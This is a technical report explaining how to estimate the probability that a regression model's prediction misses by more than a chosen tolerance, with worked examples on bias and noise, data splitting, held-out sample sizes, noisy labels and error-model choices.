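# Estimating how likely a regressor's error is to exceed a tolerance at a given input

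## What is the probability that a prediction misses by more than a tolerance?

In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting a quantity, such as the price of a house, the remaining capacity of a battery, or the right dose of a drug, rather than a category. A regressor is a trained model f that takes an input x, usually a list of measurements, and returns a number f(x). This number almost never equals the true value y exactly. Developers usually report the regressor's average error over a test set, which may be enough for choosing between two regressors but doesn't much help someone who has to act on a single prediction.

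Someone who relies on a regressor's prediction often cares about whether its error will stay within what the application can bear. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a battery owner who relies on a model of battery health and wants the probability that its error exceeds some threshold, and of a dosing model that must not be more than 10 percent off. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a system that predicts an AI model's score on a benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks. Each prediction comes with a "trust probability", an estimate of how likely it is to fall within a chosen number of points of the real score. If that probability is high enough, a laboratory can skip an expensive test.

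Metrology, the science of measurement, has used a similar probability for longer. The guide on conformity assessment from JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement standards, defines "conformance probability" as the probability that an item fulfils a specified requirement, such as a grocery scale reading between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams under a one-kilogram standard. The uncertainty comes from measuring the item rather than predicting it, but the arithmetic is much the same. The guide also treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a deviation. The acceptable error for a regressor is likewise a decision and can't be determined from data alone.

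### The definitions

The regressor f is trained and fixed. The residual is the signed error y − f(x), which is positive when the prediction is too low. The discrepancy D is a non-negative measure of how bad the error is. The formal statement here follows *Beyond the Norms* (Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024), which allows D to be any non-negative function of the true and predicted values and uses two in its experiments: the absolute error |y − f(x)| and the relative error |y − f(x)| / |f(x)|.

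Their relative error has the prediction in the denominator, not the truth, and this is convenient. The user knows f(x) before y arrives, so a tolerance of 10 percent on a predicted dose of 40 milligrams is simply an absolute tolerance of 4 milligrams, and on a predicted dose of 200 it is 20. A relative tolerance is an absolute one that grows with the prediction. (It misbehaves near f(x) = 0, where even a tiny error becomes enormous in relative terms.)

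The tolerance, ε, is the largest discrepancy the user accepts. The exceedance indicator equals 1 if a particular prediction missed by more than ε and 0 otherwise. The exceedance probability is the chance that the indicator equals 1, given the input:

p(x) = P(D > ε | X = x) = 1 − F(ε | x)

Here F is the conditional distribution function of D: F(ε | x) is the probability that the discrepancy is at most ε when the input is x. As ε grows, F rises towards 1 and p(x) falls towards 0. Knowing F(ε | x) for every ε therefore gives the exceedance probability for every tolerance. Altieri and colleagues call a prediction good when D ≤ ε but write their indicator with D ≥ ε. These conventions conflict only if an error can equal the tolerance exactly, which does happen with rounded labels. This report counts D > ε as a miss.

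The average of p(x) over all inputs is the regressor's overall miss rate. This probability is useful for a single case because it varies around that average. Altieri and colleagues point out that if p(x) were the same everywhere, no method could separate risky predictions from safe ones. Where it does vary, a user can set an alarm threshold γ and flag every prediction with p(x) > γ. If the true p(x) is known, no other rule catches more bad predictions for the same rate of false alarms.

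### Bias and noise at one input

A prediction can be risky for two rather different reasons, and a simple model separates them. Suppose, as in the opening example of Altieri and colleagues, that y = φ(x) + W, where φ(x) is the average true value at x and W is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ(x). Then

y − f(x) = [φ(x) − f(x)] + W = b(x) + W

The bias b(x) is the part of this regressor's error at x that is the same every time. (Statisticians often use "bias" for an average over many possible training sets, but here it describes one trained model.) The noise W varies from case to case even when the input is the same. The residual at x is therefore Gaussian with mean b(x) and standard deviation σ(x).

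With absolute error as the discrepancy, a miss can happen on either side. The residual exceeds ε when W > ε − b(x), which has probability Φ((b(x) − ε)/σ(x)), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard Gaussian. It falls below −ε with probability Φ((−b(x) − ε)/σ(x)). The two events cannot happen together, so

p(x) = Φ((b(x) − ε)/σ(x)) + Φ((−b(x) − ε)/σ(x))

Changing the sign of the bias swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, use the complement of this expression, the "folded normal" distribution. The name comes from taking absolute values, which folds the negative part of the bell curve onto the positive part.

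The running example uses three inputs and a tolerance of ε = 2. At input A, the regressor has no bias and the noise has standard deviation 1, so both terms equal Φ(−2) and p = 4.6 percent. At input B, the noise is the same but the regressor predicts 1.5 too low. The upper term is then Φ(−0.5), or 30.85 percent, and the lower term is Φ(−3.5), or about 0.02 percent, so p = 30.9 percent. At input C, the bias is zero but the noise has standard deviation 2, so both terms equal Φ(−1) and p = 31.7 percent.

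B and C carry almost the same risk, but the remedies differ. Someone who knew the bias at B could add 1.5 to the prediction and make B the same as A. No such correction helps at C. *Acknowledging user requirements for accuracy in computational chemistry benchmarks* (2020) shows the same contrast on real errors in quantum chemistry, though with one average correction per method rather than one per input. It compares two approximations, LDA and HSE06, on 471 systems, with 0.5 electronvolts as the acceptable error. Subtracting each method's mean error raised the share of acceptable results to about 50 percent for LDA and left it practically unchanged for HSE06.

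The Gaussian formula is more useful for teaching than for describing real errors. *Towards certification* (2024), an industrial validation exercise, reports that a regressor's residuals were systematically non-Gaussian. The analysts split the output range into ten bins and tried several families of curves in each. Johnson's SU, a family that allows skew and heavy tails, fitted well over a fairly large interval. The definition p(x) = 1 − F(ε | x) still holds when errors are not Gaussian, but the formula that computes p(x) from b and σ does not.

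### Why the ranking depends on the tolerance

At ε = 2, C is a shade riskier than B. Changing the tolerance changes more than the size of the gap.

| Input | Bias | Noise (σ) | p at ε = 1 | p at ε = 2 | p at ε = 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 31.7% | 4.6% | under 0.01% | 0.80 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 69.8% | 30.9% | 0.6% | 1.56 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 61.7% | 31.7% | 4.6% | 1.60 |

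The error is more likely to exceed a strict tolerance of ε = 1 at input B than at C, but it is about seven times as likely to exceed a lenient tolerance of ε = 4 at C as at B. The order flips at a tolerance a little above 1.9.

This happens because the two models' errors are distributed differently. A prediction is within a tight tolerance only if its residual is close to zero, and few of B's are because they cluster around 1.5. Only extreme residuals exceed a loose tolerance, and C produces far more of them because its noise is wider.

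So no single score can rank inputs correctly for every tolerance. A score that gives each input one number must put B above C, put C above B, or tie them, and each choice is wrong for at least one of ε = 1 and ε = 4. But A is safer than B and C at every tolerance, because its curve never crosses theirs. And if the regressor were unbiased everywhere, with Gaussian noise, σ(x) alone would order all inputs correctly for any absolute tolerance. The ranking can change with the tolerance when bias and noise vary separately, or when the error distribution changes shape from input to input.

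In practice, the choice of tolerance can change the task considerably. On a wine-quality dataset, with the tolerance measured in standard deviations of the training set, Altieri and colleagues found that 87.4 percent of predictions were bad at ε = 0.1 and 46.8 percent at ε = 0.5. They describe each tolerance as giving "a fundamentally different detection problem", and the crossing of B and C is a small example of why.

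### How p(x) differs from intervals, variances and average errors

Most work on uncertainty in regression reports something other than p(x), most often a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain y with a probability set in advance, often 90 or 95 percent. Singh and colleagues compare this with the task where the user fixes the range, here f(x) ± ε, and asks for the probability that it contains y.

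The central 95 percent intervals for A and B are both 3.92 wide, although B is almost seven times as likely to miss by more than 2. B's risk is higher because its interval is centered 1.5 above the prediction. Making the intervals symmetric around f(x) accounts for this bias and gives ±1.96 for A, ±3.14 for B and ±3.92 for C. However, the ranking then depends on the chosen probability, just as it earlier depended on the tolerance. B's interval is narrower than C's at 95 percent but wider at 50 percent, where the intervals are ±1.50 for B and ±1.35 for C.

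A single interval gives one point on the curve, but it starts from a probability and gives a width, rather than the reverse. A whole family of nested intervals is enough to recover p(x), since we can widen the interval until it fills f(x) ± ε and take the probability left outside. Singh and colleagues base their method on this inversion, although they prove their result about the resulting probability only on average over inputs, not at a particular input.

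BenchPress shows why a user might want both an interval and a trust probability. Its predictions have a median error of 4.6 points, but its 90 percent intervals are about 27 points wide. An interval that wide gives little guidance to a laboratory that can tolerate an error of 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the trust probability alongside the interval.

The conditional variance, σ²(x), is an even poorer substitute when there is bias. It is 1 at both A and B. A variance that a model learns from its own errors is harder still to interpret, because it includes bias as well as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this on synthetic data with a curve that oscillates sharply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where there is a lot. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that each output a mean and a variance.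 On the left, the networks failed to fit the curve, and the ensemble's noise estimate was far too high.

An error model, meaning a second model that predicts the first one's errors, can get the average squared error exactly right and still give the wrong exceedance probabilities. Suppose it describes B as unbiased with variance b² + σ² = 3.25, which equals B's true average squared error. It then understates the exceedance probability at ε = 1, giving 57.9 percent instead of 69.8 percent, and overstates it at ε = 4, giving roughly four times the true 0.6 percent.

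The remaining option is to predict the expected error, as Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Calibrating Conditional Risk* by training a second model to estimate a regressor's average loss given the input. This is a sensible target when harm grows steadily with the size of the error, but it is less suited to harm that begins only when the error passes a limit. B and C have nearly equal mean absolute errors, 1.56 and 1.60, but very different chances of missing by more than 4. By Markov's inequality, p(x) cannot exceed the mean discrepancy at x divided by ε. For B at ε = 4 this bound is 39 percent, which is too loose to be much use.

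The mean absolute error over a benchmark does not determine how often predictions miss a tolerance. *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (2020) reports on a machine-learning method in chemistry with a mean absolute error of 0.86 kilocalories per mole, which is within the field's usual target of 1, but about 30 percent of its predictions missed that target. Pernot and Savin show that, even among Gaussian errors, a mean absolute error of 2 is compatible with a 95th percentile of absolute error anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on how much of the error is bias.

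### Each input comes only once

The same input almost never appears often enough to estimate p(x) by counting misses. Vasilyev and colleagues note that when inputs are images or text, there is typically only one realized loss for each x. The exceedance indicator is then 0 or 1, and either value is compatible with p(x) = 0.3.

This is an old difficulty with one-off events. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with life insurance. Nobody can measure the probability that Alice will die within a year, because she will either die or not. An insurer can only measure the death rate in a group she belongs to, and she belongs to many, such as women of 65, women of 65 with high blood pressure, and women of 65 with high blood pressure and a particular job. Each group has a different death rate, and the group that matches Alice in every respect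 contains only Alice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of the problem and argues that it is not a real one, since people construct probabilities with models. On either view, an estimate of p(x) has to use data from other inputs, and somebody has to decide which ones count as similar.

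BenchPress estimates this probability from held-out predictions whose true scores are known. It sorts them into bins by an estimated risk score and counts how many in each bin fall within the tolerance. A new prediction gets a probability based on those counts. The probability describes predictions with a similar risk score, so it applies to the new prediction only to the extent that the risk score groups it with comparable ones.

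The probability p(x) also depends on what information x contains, as a toy problem from Pernot and Savin shows. The true value is (1 + x)², the approximation is 1 + 2.75x, and x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with no noise. With a tolerance of 0.1, the approximation misses for about 54 percent of inputs. Someone who can see x knows whether the approximation will miss, so p(x) is always 0 or 1, while someone who cannot see x can do no better than assign a 54 percent chance to every input. Both probabilities are correct given the information available.

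Outcomes alone cannot always distinguish such situations. Roth and colleagues imagine one place where the probability of rain is one half every day, and another where a random half of the days were certain in advance to be wet and the rest certain to be dry. The weather records would look the same. Likewise, an error model that reports 50 percent for every input might be right, or it might be averaging over predictions certain to miss by more than the tolerance and predictions certain not to, which a better description of the input would separate. If another model did better on new data, that would show that misses could be predicted better than with a flat 50 percent, but failing to find such a model would not prove that 50 percent was right. The exceedance indicator is a yes-or-no label, like rain, and Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves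 that without assumptions about the data, confidence intervals for the probability of such a label cannot be shorter than a certain length.

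## Which data can the errors be learned from?

Estimating p(x) requires examples of the regressor's errors. Residuals on the training set are the easiest to collect because those labels already exist, but they are usually smaller than the errors on new cases. This is because training pulls the predictions towards the training labels, including their noise. In an extreme case, a regressor copies the label of the nearest training case. Every training case is its own nearest neighbor, so all the training residuals are zero, however poor the predictions are elsewhere.

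### How far training residuals understate the risk

The effect is easiest to calculate for a regressor that predicts the same constant everywhere, fitted by least squares to just two labels, y₁ and y₂. Suppose each label is the true mean plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The fitted constant is the average of the two labels, so

training residual: y₁ − (y₁ + y₂)/2 = (y₁ − y₂)/2, with variance 0.5σ²

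error on a new label: y − (y₁ + y₂)/2, with variance σ² + 0.5σ² = 1.5σ²

The noise in y₁ appears in both the label and the prediction, so half of it cancels. None of the noise in a new label cancels, and the error of the average adds to it. At a tolerance of 2σ, the exceedance rate estimated from the training residuals is 0.5 percent, while the real rate is about 10 percent.

A case's leverage, h, is the weight of its own label in its fitted value, and here it is 0.5. In any least-squares regression with the right form and constant noise variance σ², the training residual has variance (1 − h)σ², while the error on a fresh response at the same input has variance (1 + h)σ². The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so 50 coefficients and 100 training cases give an average leverage of 0.5. With 10 coefficients the average is 0.1. At that leverage the gap is much smaller, with training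 residuals exceeding the tolerance 3.5 percent of the time and fresh errors 5.7 percent.

In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) simulated least squares with 100 training cases and between 5 and 200 coefficients. One of their methods uses the 90th percentile of the absolute training residuals as a margin of error. The share of new cases within this margin fell well below 90 percent as the number of coefficients grew, and it was zero from 100 coefficients on, where the fit passes through every training label. They also prove that margins based on training residuals are roughly right if leaving a case out of training barely changes the prediction, even at that case.

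The 10 percent in the two-label example is an average over possible training labels. Once the labels are drawn, the fitted constant has a fixed bias b, which varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.71σ. The exceedance probability is 4.6 percent if b is zero, 10 percent if b is one standard deviation from zero, and 28 percent if it is two. The user of a particular regressor wants the probability for that regressor's b, and only some sources of errors can be used to estimate it.

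### Errors on cases outside the training set

*Beyond Data Splitting* (Cho and Awan, 2026) describes the problem as a loss of exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would change the joint distribution of their errors. If the training set included the new case, its error would be exchangeable with the others. In practice, the known errors are for cases the model was trained on, while the new case was left out of training.

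The simplest remedy is to hold out some labeled cases, train on the rest, and compute the errors on the held-out cases. This requires fitting one model, and the errors are those of the regressor that will be used, provided nobody retrains it on the full dataset afterwards. However, the two sets must share the labeled data, and Barber and colleagues point out that a small training set gives a poor regressor while a small held-out set gives noisy estimates.

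The held-out cases must also not be closely related to the training cases. Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *PRISM*, predict the winners of cricket matches from the state of play after each over, so one match supplies many observations with the same outcome. They keep all of these observations in the same part of the split. Errors on a validation set are also somewhat optimistic if a developer chose the regressor's settings to make them small.

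Cross-fitting gives an out-of-sample error for every case. The developer divides the n cases into K folds and trains K regressors, each on all the folds but one, then uses each regressor to predict the fold it was trained without. The developer then trains the regressor to deploy on all n cases. No labeled cases are withheld from the deployed regressor, but the errors come from the K other regressors, each trained on only n − n/K cases. Accuracy generally improves with more training data, so cross-validation typically overestimates the error, according to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). The difference can be tiny, as in a toy example from *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023), where the mean absolute error averaged 0.859 in cross-validation with 80 training cases and 0.851 for models trained on all 90.

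The deployed regressor's own bias is harder to estimate. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that for least squares with Gaussian noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the deployed regressor's actual error, given the training inputs. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals of the full fit, which in this model are independent of the fitted coefficients that determine the actual error. So cross-validation estimates the average error over possible training sets, not the error of the deployed regressor.

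An error model trained on cross-fitted errors can learn a bias that all the regressors share, such as that of a straight line fitted to a curve. In the least-squares setting, these errors carry no information about bias that the deployed regressor acquired by chance from its particular training labels. This may not hold for other algorithms. *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests* (2023) reports that for random forests, which average many decision trees, the error estimates were closer, on average, to the actual forest's error than to the average error over training sets.

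Leave-one-out is cross-fitting with one case per fold. Each regressor gets nearly the full training set, but n regressors must be fitted. For least squares, *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) describes a shortcut, which is to divide each training residual by 1 − h, where h is the case's leverage. In the two-label example this gives y₁ − y₂, with variance 2σ² and an exceedance rate of 15.7 percent. That rate is too high because a constant fitted to one label is considerably less accurate than one fitted to two. At a leverage of 0.1 the mismatch almost disappears, with an estimated rate of 5.8 percent and a true rate of 5.7 percent.

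*Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) warns that the approach can fail if one training case changes the predictions a lot. In a simulation by Barber and colleagues with 100 coefficients and 100 training cases, margins from leave-one-out residuals covered only about half of new cases instead of the intended 90 percent. Their alternative, the jackknife+, covered 90 percent. It also computes all n leave-one-out predictions for the new case, and the interval widens when they disagree.

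Random forests supply out-of-sample errors with no extra fits. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63.2 percent of the cases on average, as *ggRandomForests* (2016) explains. The remaining cases are "out-of-bag" for that tree. Predicting each case with only the trees that left it out gives its out-of-bag error. This requires fitting one forest, whereas K-fold cross-fitting requires K, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) notes. Each out-of-bag error comes from a smaller forest, with a little over a third of the trees on average. Lu and Hardin (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation*, prove that the difference between this smaller forest and the full one vanishes as the number of trees grows.

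Cho and Awan instead reuse the training data and bound how far the coverage of prediction sets can fall below its target as a result. They train the model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one case can change the model, and derive the bound from that limit. The method needs one training run and no data split, but the noise reduces accuracy, and the size of the bound depends on the privacy level.

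### Reuse of the training set in practice

Forecasters still commonly learn the errors from training residuals. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (Allen, Pescara and Ziegel, 2025) studies a popular method that fits a regression, predicts the new case, and adds each training residual to the prediction to form a distribution. The result is calibrated on the training data by construction, but this does not guarantee calibration on new outcomes. One fix is to add the new case to the training data, refit the regression for every possible value of its label, and report the range of resulting distributions. This often requires too much computation, and for ordinary least squares the range is typically too wide to be informative. Taking the residuals from a separate split of the data requires much less computation.

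Altieri and colleagues also reused the training set. They trained each regressor on 90 percent of a dataset and fitted their error models to the same cases. One kind of error model estimates the distribution of y given x, then uses the regressor's prediction to calculate how much of that distribution lies outside the tolerance. The other kind estimates the distribution of D given x directly, so it learns from training discrepancies. The models based on D tended to detect bad predictions less well, "possibly due to how the regressor is used during training". That would be consistent with training discrepancies being too small, though Altieri and colleagues do not name the reuse of data as the cause. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse, because the two kinds of model also estimate different things. There were exceptions, such as the naval dataset, where a model based on D did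 best.

Some recent pipelines rule out this kind of reuse. Swarup and Hiremath train their error detector only on held-out or out-of-fold predictions, to avoid what they call "overly optimistic error estimates". Their detector flags likely mistakes by a classifier, not a regressor.

Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) use both training and validation errors in *Two-Stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems*. They model a refinery unit and a gas turbine, with 70 percent of the data for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. They train a second neural network to predict the first one's signed residuals on the training set, and use the size of the predicted residual as a risk score. They then use the validation errors to set the threshold for a high score, and keep that threshold fixed during testing.

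For one refinery product, adding the predicted residuals back to the first network's output cut the root mean square error on test data from 10.3 to 4.7 grams per second. So the training residuals contained information about where the first network was biased. Residuals like these can help rank inputs by risk even if exceedance probabilities calculated from them would be too low.

### How many held-out cases are enough?

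If the true exceedance rate is 2 percent, 1,000 held-out cases contain about 20 exceedances. The count follows a binomial distribution, so with m independent held-out cases the estimated rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/m) = √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.44 percentage points

A rough 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9 percent. The standard error is 22 percent of the rate, and when exceedances are rare, this ratio depends almost entirely on how many there are. Reducing the ratio to 10 percent takes about 4,900 cases.

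That precision is for the overall rate. For p(x) at one input, only cases with similar errors are directly informative. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are similar enough. If the local rate is also 2 percent, we expect one exceedance among them and have a 36 percent chance of seeing none. If the local rate is 10 percent, we expect five, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 4.2 percentage points.

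Even 50 similar cases may be hard to find when x has many components. With ten independent, uniformly distributed components, a box that holds 5 percent of the cases has to span 74 percent of each component's range, so the cases in it can differ widely. Lu and Hardin use a random forest to measure similarity, giving more weight to the out-of-bag errors of cases that often land in the same final branch of a tree as x. An error model can also use more distant cases if it assumes that risk varies smoothly or follows a simple formula, but its estimates then depend on that assumption.

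The experiments of Altieri and colleagues show this scarcity. Their concrete dataset has 1,030 cases, with about 103 in each test set. Loosening the tolerance cut the share of bad predictions from 36.7 to 6.4 percent, or from about 38 to 7 per test set. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. With the looser tolerance, the standard deviation of one detector's AUROC over ten random splits rose from 3.8 to 14.2 points. Ansar and colleagues had about 123 validation cases for the refinery and considered error thresholds that put 5 to 20 percent of them in the high-error class, leaving about 6 to 25 high-error cases for setting an alarm threshold.

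Cross-fitting makes more errors available, but they are not independent, because each case helps to train the regressors that predict the others. Bates and colleagues show the effect on a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Their confidence intervals should have missed the true error rate 10 percent of the time but missed it 31 percent of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Errors from grouped data can also be dependent. Swarup and Hiremath's test set has 2,568 observations from only 142 matches, so the binomial formula with m = 2,568 would give far too small a standard error.

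### Noisy labels in the held-out set

Held-out labels can be wrong. For example, the turbine records that Ansar and colleagues use contain sensor noise. If the recorded label is the true value plus an independent measurement error with standard deviation τ, the measured residual has variance σ² + τ². At input A of the running example, where σ = 1 and ε = 2, measurement noise with τ = 1 raises the apparent exceedance probability from 4.6 to 15.7 percent. More held-out data with the same noise would make the estimate of 15.7 percent more precise, but would not move it towards 4.6 percent.

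The 15.7 percent figure is the correct probability that the next sensor reading will differ from the prediction by more than the tolerance, but it is too high for the true quantity. If τ is known and the errors are Gaussian, an analyst can subtract τ² from the variance before calculating p(x). An analyst who has kept only the exceedance indicators has no such simple correction.

Occasional gross labeling mistakes matter most when real misses are rare. If 1 percent of labels are so wrong that they always register as misses, a true rate of 2 percent looks like 3 percent, and a third of the apparent misses are false. Rechecking the labels of the 30 apparent misses in 1,000 cases takes little work and is worth doing, but it won't find real misses that a labeling error has hidden.

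An error shared by the training and held-out labels makes the regressor look more accurate than it is, and only labels from a different instrument would reveal the error. Suppose the sensor reads 1.5 too high throughout. The regressor learns the offset, and the held-out residuals still center on zero. The exceedance probability at an input like A then appears to be 4.6 percent, but measured against the true quantity it is 30.9 percent, the same as at B.

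## How is the distribution of errors at a given input estimated?

Held-out data provide only one residual for each input. To find p(x) at a new input, an error model has to use these residuals to estimate the whole distribution of errors there, usually without a held-out case at exactly that input. Every estimator therefore assumes something about how similar errors at different inputs are, and its estimates are wrong where that assumption fails.

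### Modeling the outcome or modeling the error

With a model of the outcome Y given x, the exceedance probability is

p(x) = P(Y < f(x) − ε | x) + P(Y > f(x) + ε | x)

A model of the discrepancy D given x gives the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance ε as 1 − F(ε | x), where F is the cumulative distribution function of D given x. Altieri and colleagues note that modeling Y and modeling D are equivalent in theory, because the distribution of Y determines that of D. In practice, they are different learning problems.

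A model of Y doesn't involve the regressor until the last step. Developers can therefore train the two in parallel, and they can replace the regressor or switch between absolute and relative error without retraining the model of Y. A model of D has to be trained after the regressor, and it goes out of date when the regressor changes.

The drawback of modeling Y is that any mistake about where Y is centered is counted as bias in the regressor. If the model of Y has the right noise at input A but puts the center 1 too high, the exceedance probability at ε = 2 comes out at 16.0 percent instead of 4.6 percent. A mistake can also hide real bias. If the model of Y is 1.5 too low at input B, just as the regressor is, p comes out at 4.6 percent instead of 30.9 percent. Two neural networks trained on the same data may well share such a mistake.

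A model of D avoids the problem because each held-out discrepancy already includes the regressor's bias. D also reduces a complicated outcome to one number. Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, trained a model that simulates magnetized fluids on a 512 × 512 grid with six physical quantities at each point. A model of Y would need a joint distribution over more than 1.5 million values, whereas the discrepancy is a single mean squared error.

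But D discards the sign of the error, and its distribution is cut off at zero. At input A, D has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.60. A Gaussian with these values puts 9 percent of its probability below zero, although D can't be negative, and gives p = 2.3 percent at ε = 2, which is half the true value.

A common compromise is to model the signed residual, R = Y − f(x), and add the probabilities that R > ε and R < −ε. This keeps the sign of the error and still uses the regressor's own errors. It also fails less badly than a model of Y, because many estimators shrink towards zero where data are scarce, and predicting a residual of zero means trusting the regressor.

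### Pooled and scaled residuals

The simplest estimator ignores x. It pools all m held-out residuals and takes the share beyond the tolerance:

p̂ = (number of cases with |rᵢ| > ε) / m

This assumes that errors have the same distribution at every input. If the held-out data contain equal numbers of cases like A, B and C, the pooled estimate at ε = 2 is 22.4 percent for all three. That is right on average but can't rank them. (With a relative tolerance the estimate does vary, because the permitted absolute error grows with f(x).)

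A less drastic assumption is that the size of the errors varies with x but the shape of their distribution doesn't. The analyst estimates a typical size σ̂(x), divides each held-out residual by the estimate at its own input, and pools the results:

p̂(x) = share of cases with |rᵢ| / σ̂(xᵢ) > ε / σ̂(x)

*Variance function estimation in regression model via aggregation procedures* (Zaoui, 2021) describes two standard ways to estimate σ²(x). The direct method estimates the average of Y² and the average of Y separately, then subtracts the square of the second from the first. The result can be negative. For example, if Y has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the average of Y² is 101. If the mean is estimated as 10.1, which is 1 percent too high, the estimated variance is 101 − 102.01 = −1.01.

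The residual-based method trains a second regression to predict squared residuals from x. Zaoui prefers it because it is more tractable, although some versions, such as local polynomial fits, can also produce negative variance estimates. Modeling the logarithm of the variance prevents this. Zaoui builds candidate estimators on one sample, then uses a second sample to select the best one or find their best weighted average.

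Squared residuals include the bias as well as the noise, so σ̂ at input B is √3.25, or 1.80, rather than the noise's standard deviation of 1. The scaled estimator still does fairly well on the running example. With equal numbers of A, B and C and enough data to learn σ̂ exactly, it gives 3.6, 28.1 and 33.9 percent, against true values of 4.6, 30.9 and 31.7. The remaining errors arise because the estimator averages the distributions of scaled residuals across inputs, and these differ in shape. B's scaled residuals cluster on one side of zero, while those of A and C don't.

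With less data, the main difficulty is getting an accurate σ̂(x). For Gaussian residuals, the average of k squared residuals has a standard error of √(2/k) times the variance, which is 45 percent of the variance with ten similar cases. At input A, changing the variance estimate by one standard error moves the Gaussian estimate of p from 4.6 percent down to 0.7 percent or up to 9.6 percent.

### Gaussians, mixtures and the wrong shape

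Instead of pooling scaled residuals, the analyst can assume a formula for their distribution and let its parameters depend on x. For a conditional Gaussian, a neural network outputs a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which for one residual r is, up to a constant,

log s(x) + (r − m(x))² / (2s(x)²)

The exceedance probability then follows from the folded-normal formula, with m(x) and s(x) in place of the true bias and noise. This is exact for A, B and C if the network learns both outputs correctly. Many error models instead fix the mean at zero, which underestimates the probability at input B. The true probability of exceeding ε = 2 there is 30.9 percent. A zero-centered Gaussian with B's true noise, σ = 1, gives 4.6 percent, and one fitted to the squared residuals, with a variance of 3.25, gives 26.7 percent. A better variance estimate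 can't close the remaining gap, because no zero-centered Gaussian has B's shape.

A Gaussian estimate is further off when the error distribution has two peaks. Suppose the residual at some input is close to −3 half the time and close to +3 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each. About 98 percent of predictions at that input miss by more than 2, but the best-fitting Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 3.04, gives an estimate of 51 percent.

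A Gaussian mixture can represent this case. Its exceedance probability is the weighted sum of its components' exceedance probabilities. The extra flexibility requires more data, and a component that fits only a few training errors can make the distribution far too narrow there. Altieri and colleagues used both a conditional Gaussian averaged over ten networks and a mixture estimator called KNIFE with 256 components.

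Other formulas allow skew with fewer parameters. Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions*, extend a method called ACCRUE, which originally placed a Gaussian around each prediction. One extension is a two-piece Gaussian, with spread σ₁ below the prediction and σ₂ above it. Its exceedance probability is

p̂(x) = 2[σ₁Φ(−ε/σ₁) + σ₂Φ(−ε/σ₂)] / (σ₁ + σ₂)

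The other is an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. A neural network learns how the parameters depend on x. Its loss combines a measure of overall calibration with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. The CRPS is the squared difference between the predicted distribution function and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value, integrated over all values. For a distribution of D, this is the squared error of the exceedance probability, integrated over all tolerances.

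Bandy and colleagues also tested what happens when the formula is wrong by fitting both extensions to errors generated from a gamma distribution, which neither can reproduce. The 50 percent intervals matched the true ones closely, but the 95 percent intervals tended to be too narrow. Exceedance probabilities at loose tolerances depend on the outer part of the distribution, so they would tend to be too low.

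D itself can be modeled with a Gaussian on its logarithm, which rules out negative values. Scheinker fitted one to the simulator's errors, with the mean and spread depending on a signal available without the true answer. The simulator runs forward in time and then backward, and the signal is the distance between its starting and ending points. On 50 held-out simulations, 68 percent of the errors were within a factor of 1.14 of their predicted values and 95 percent within a factor of 1.29. The average spread on the log scale was 0.13. At that spread, the error has about an 8 percent chance of exceeding a tolerance set 20 percent above the predicted median.

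Scheinker fitted an error model to training simulations. Across all held-out cases, the average gap between its stated coverage and the observed coverage was 1.3 percentage points, but the gap reached 27 points at some of the later time steps. For a second benchmark, where errors on the training simulations were on average 4.8 times too small, Scheinker fitted the model to validation simulations instead.

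### Quantile regression

Quantile regression needs no formula for the distribution. It learns a set of percentiles of the residual, each as a function of x. For the percentile at level τ, training minimizes the pinball loss, which for a residual r and a predicted percentile q is

τ(r − q) if r ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − r) if r < q

At τ = 0.9, the loss for an estimate q that is 1 below the residual is nine times the loss for one that is 1 above it. The average loss is smallest when 10 percent of residuals lie above q, which makes q their 90th percentile.

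To find p(x), the analyst looks up the percentile levels of ε and −ε. At input B, the true 60th and 70th percentiles of the residual are 1.75 and 2.02. Interpolating between them puts ε = 2 at level 69.1 percent, so 30.9 percent of residuals lie above 2, and almost none lie below −2. This estimate matches the true value without assuming a shape for the residual distribution.

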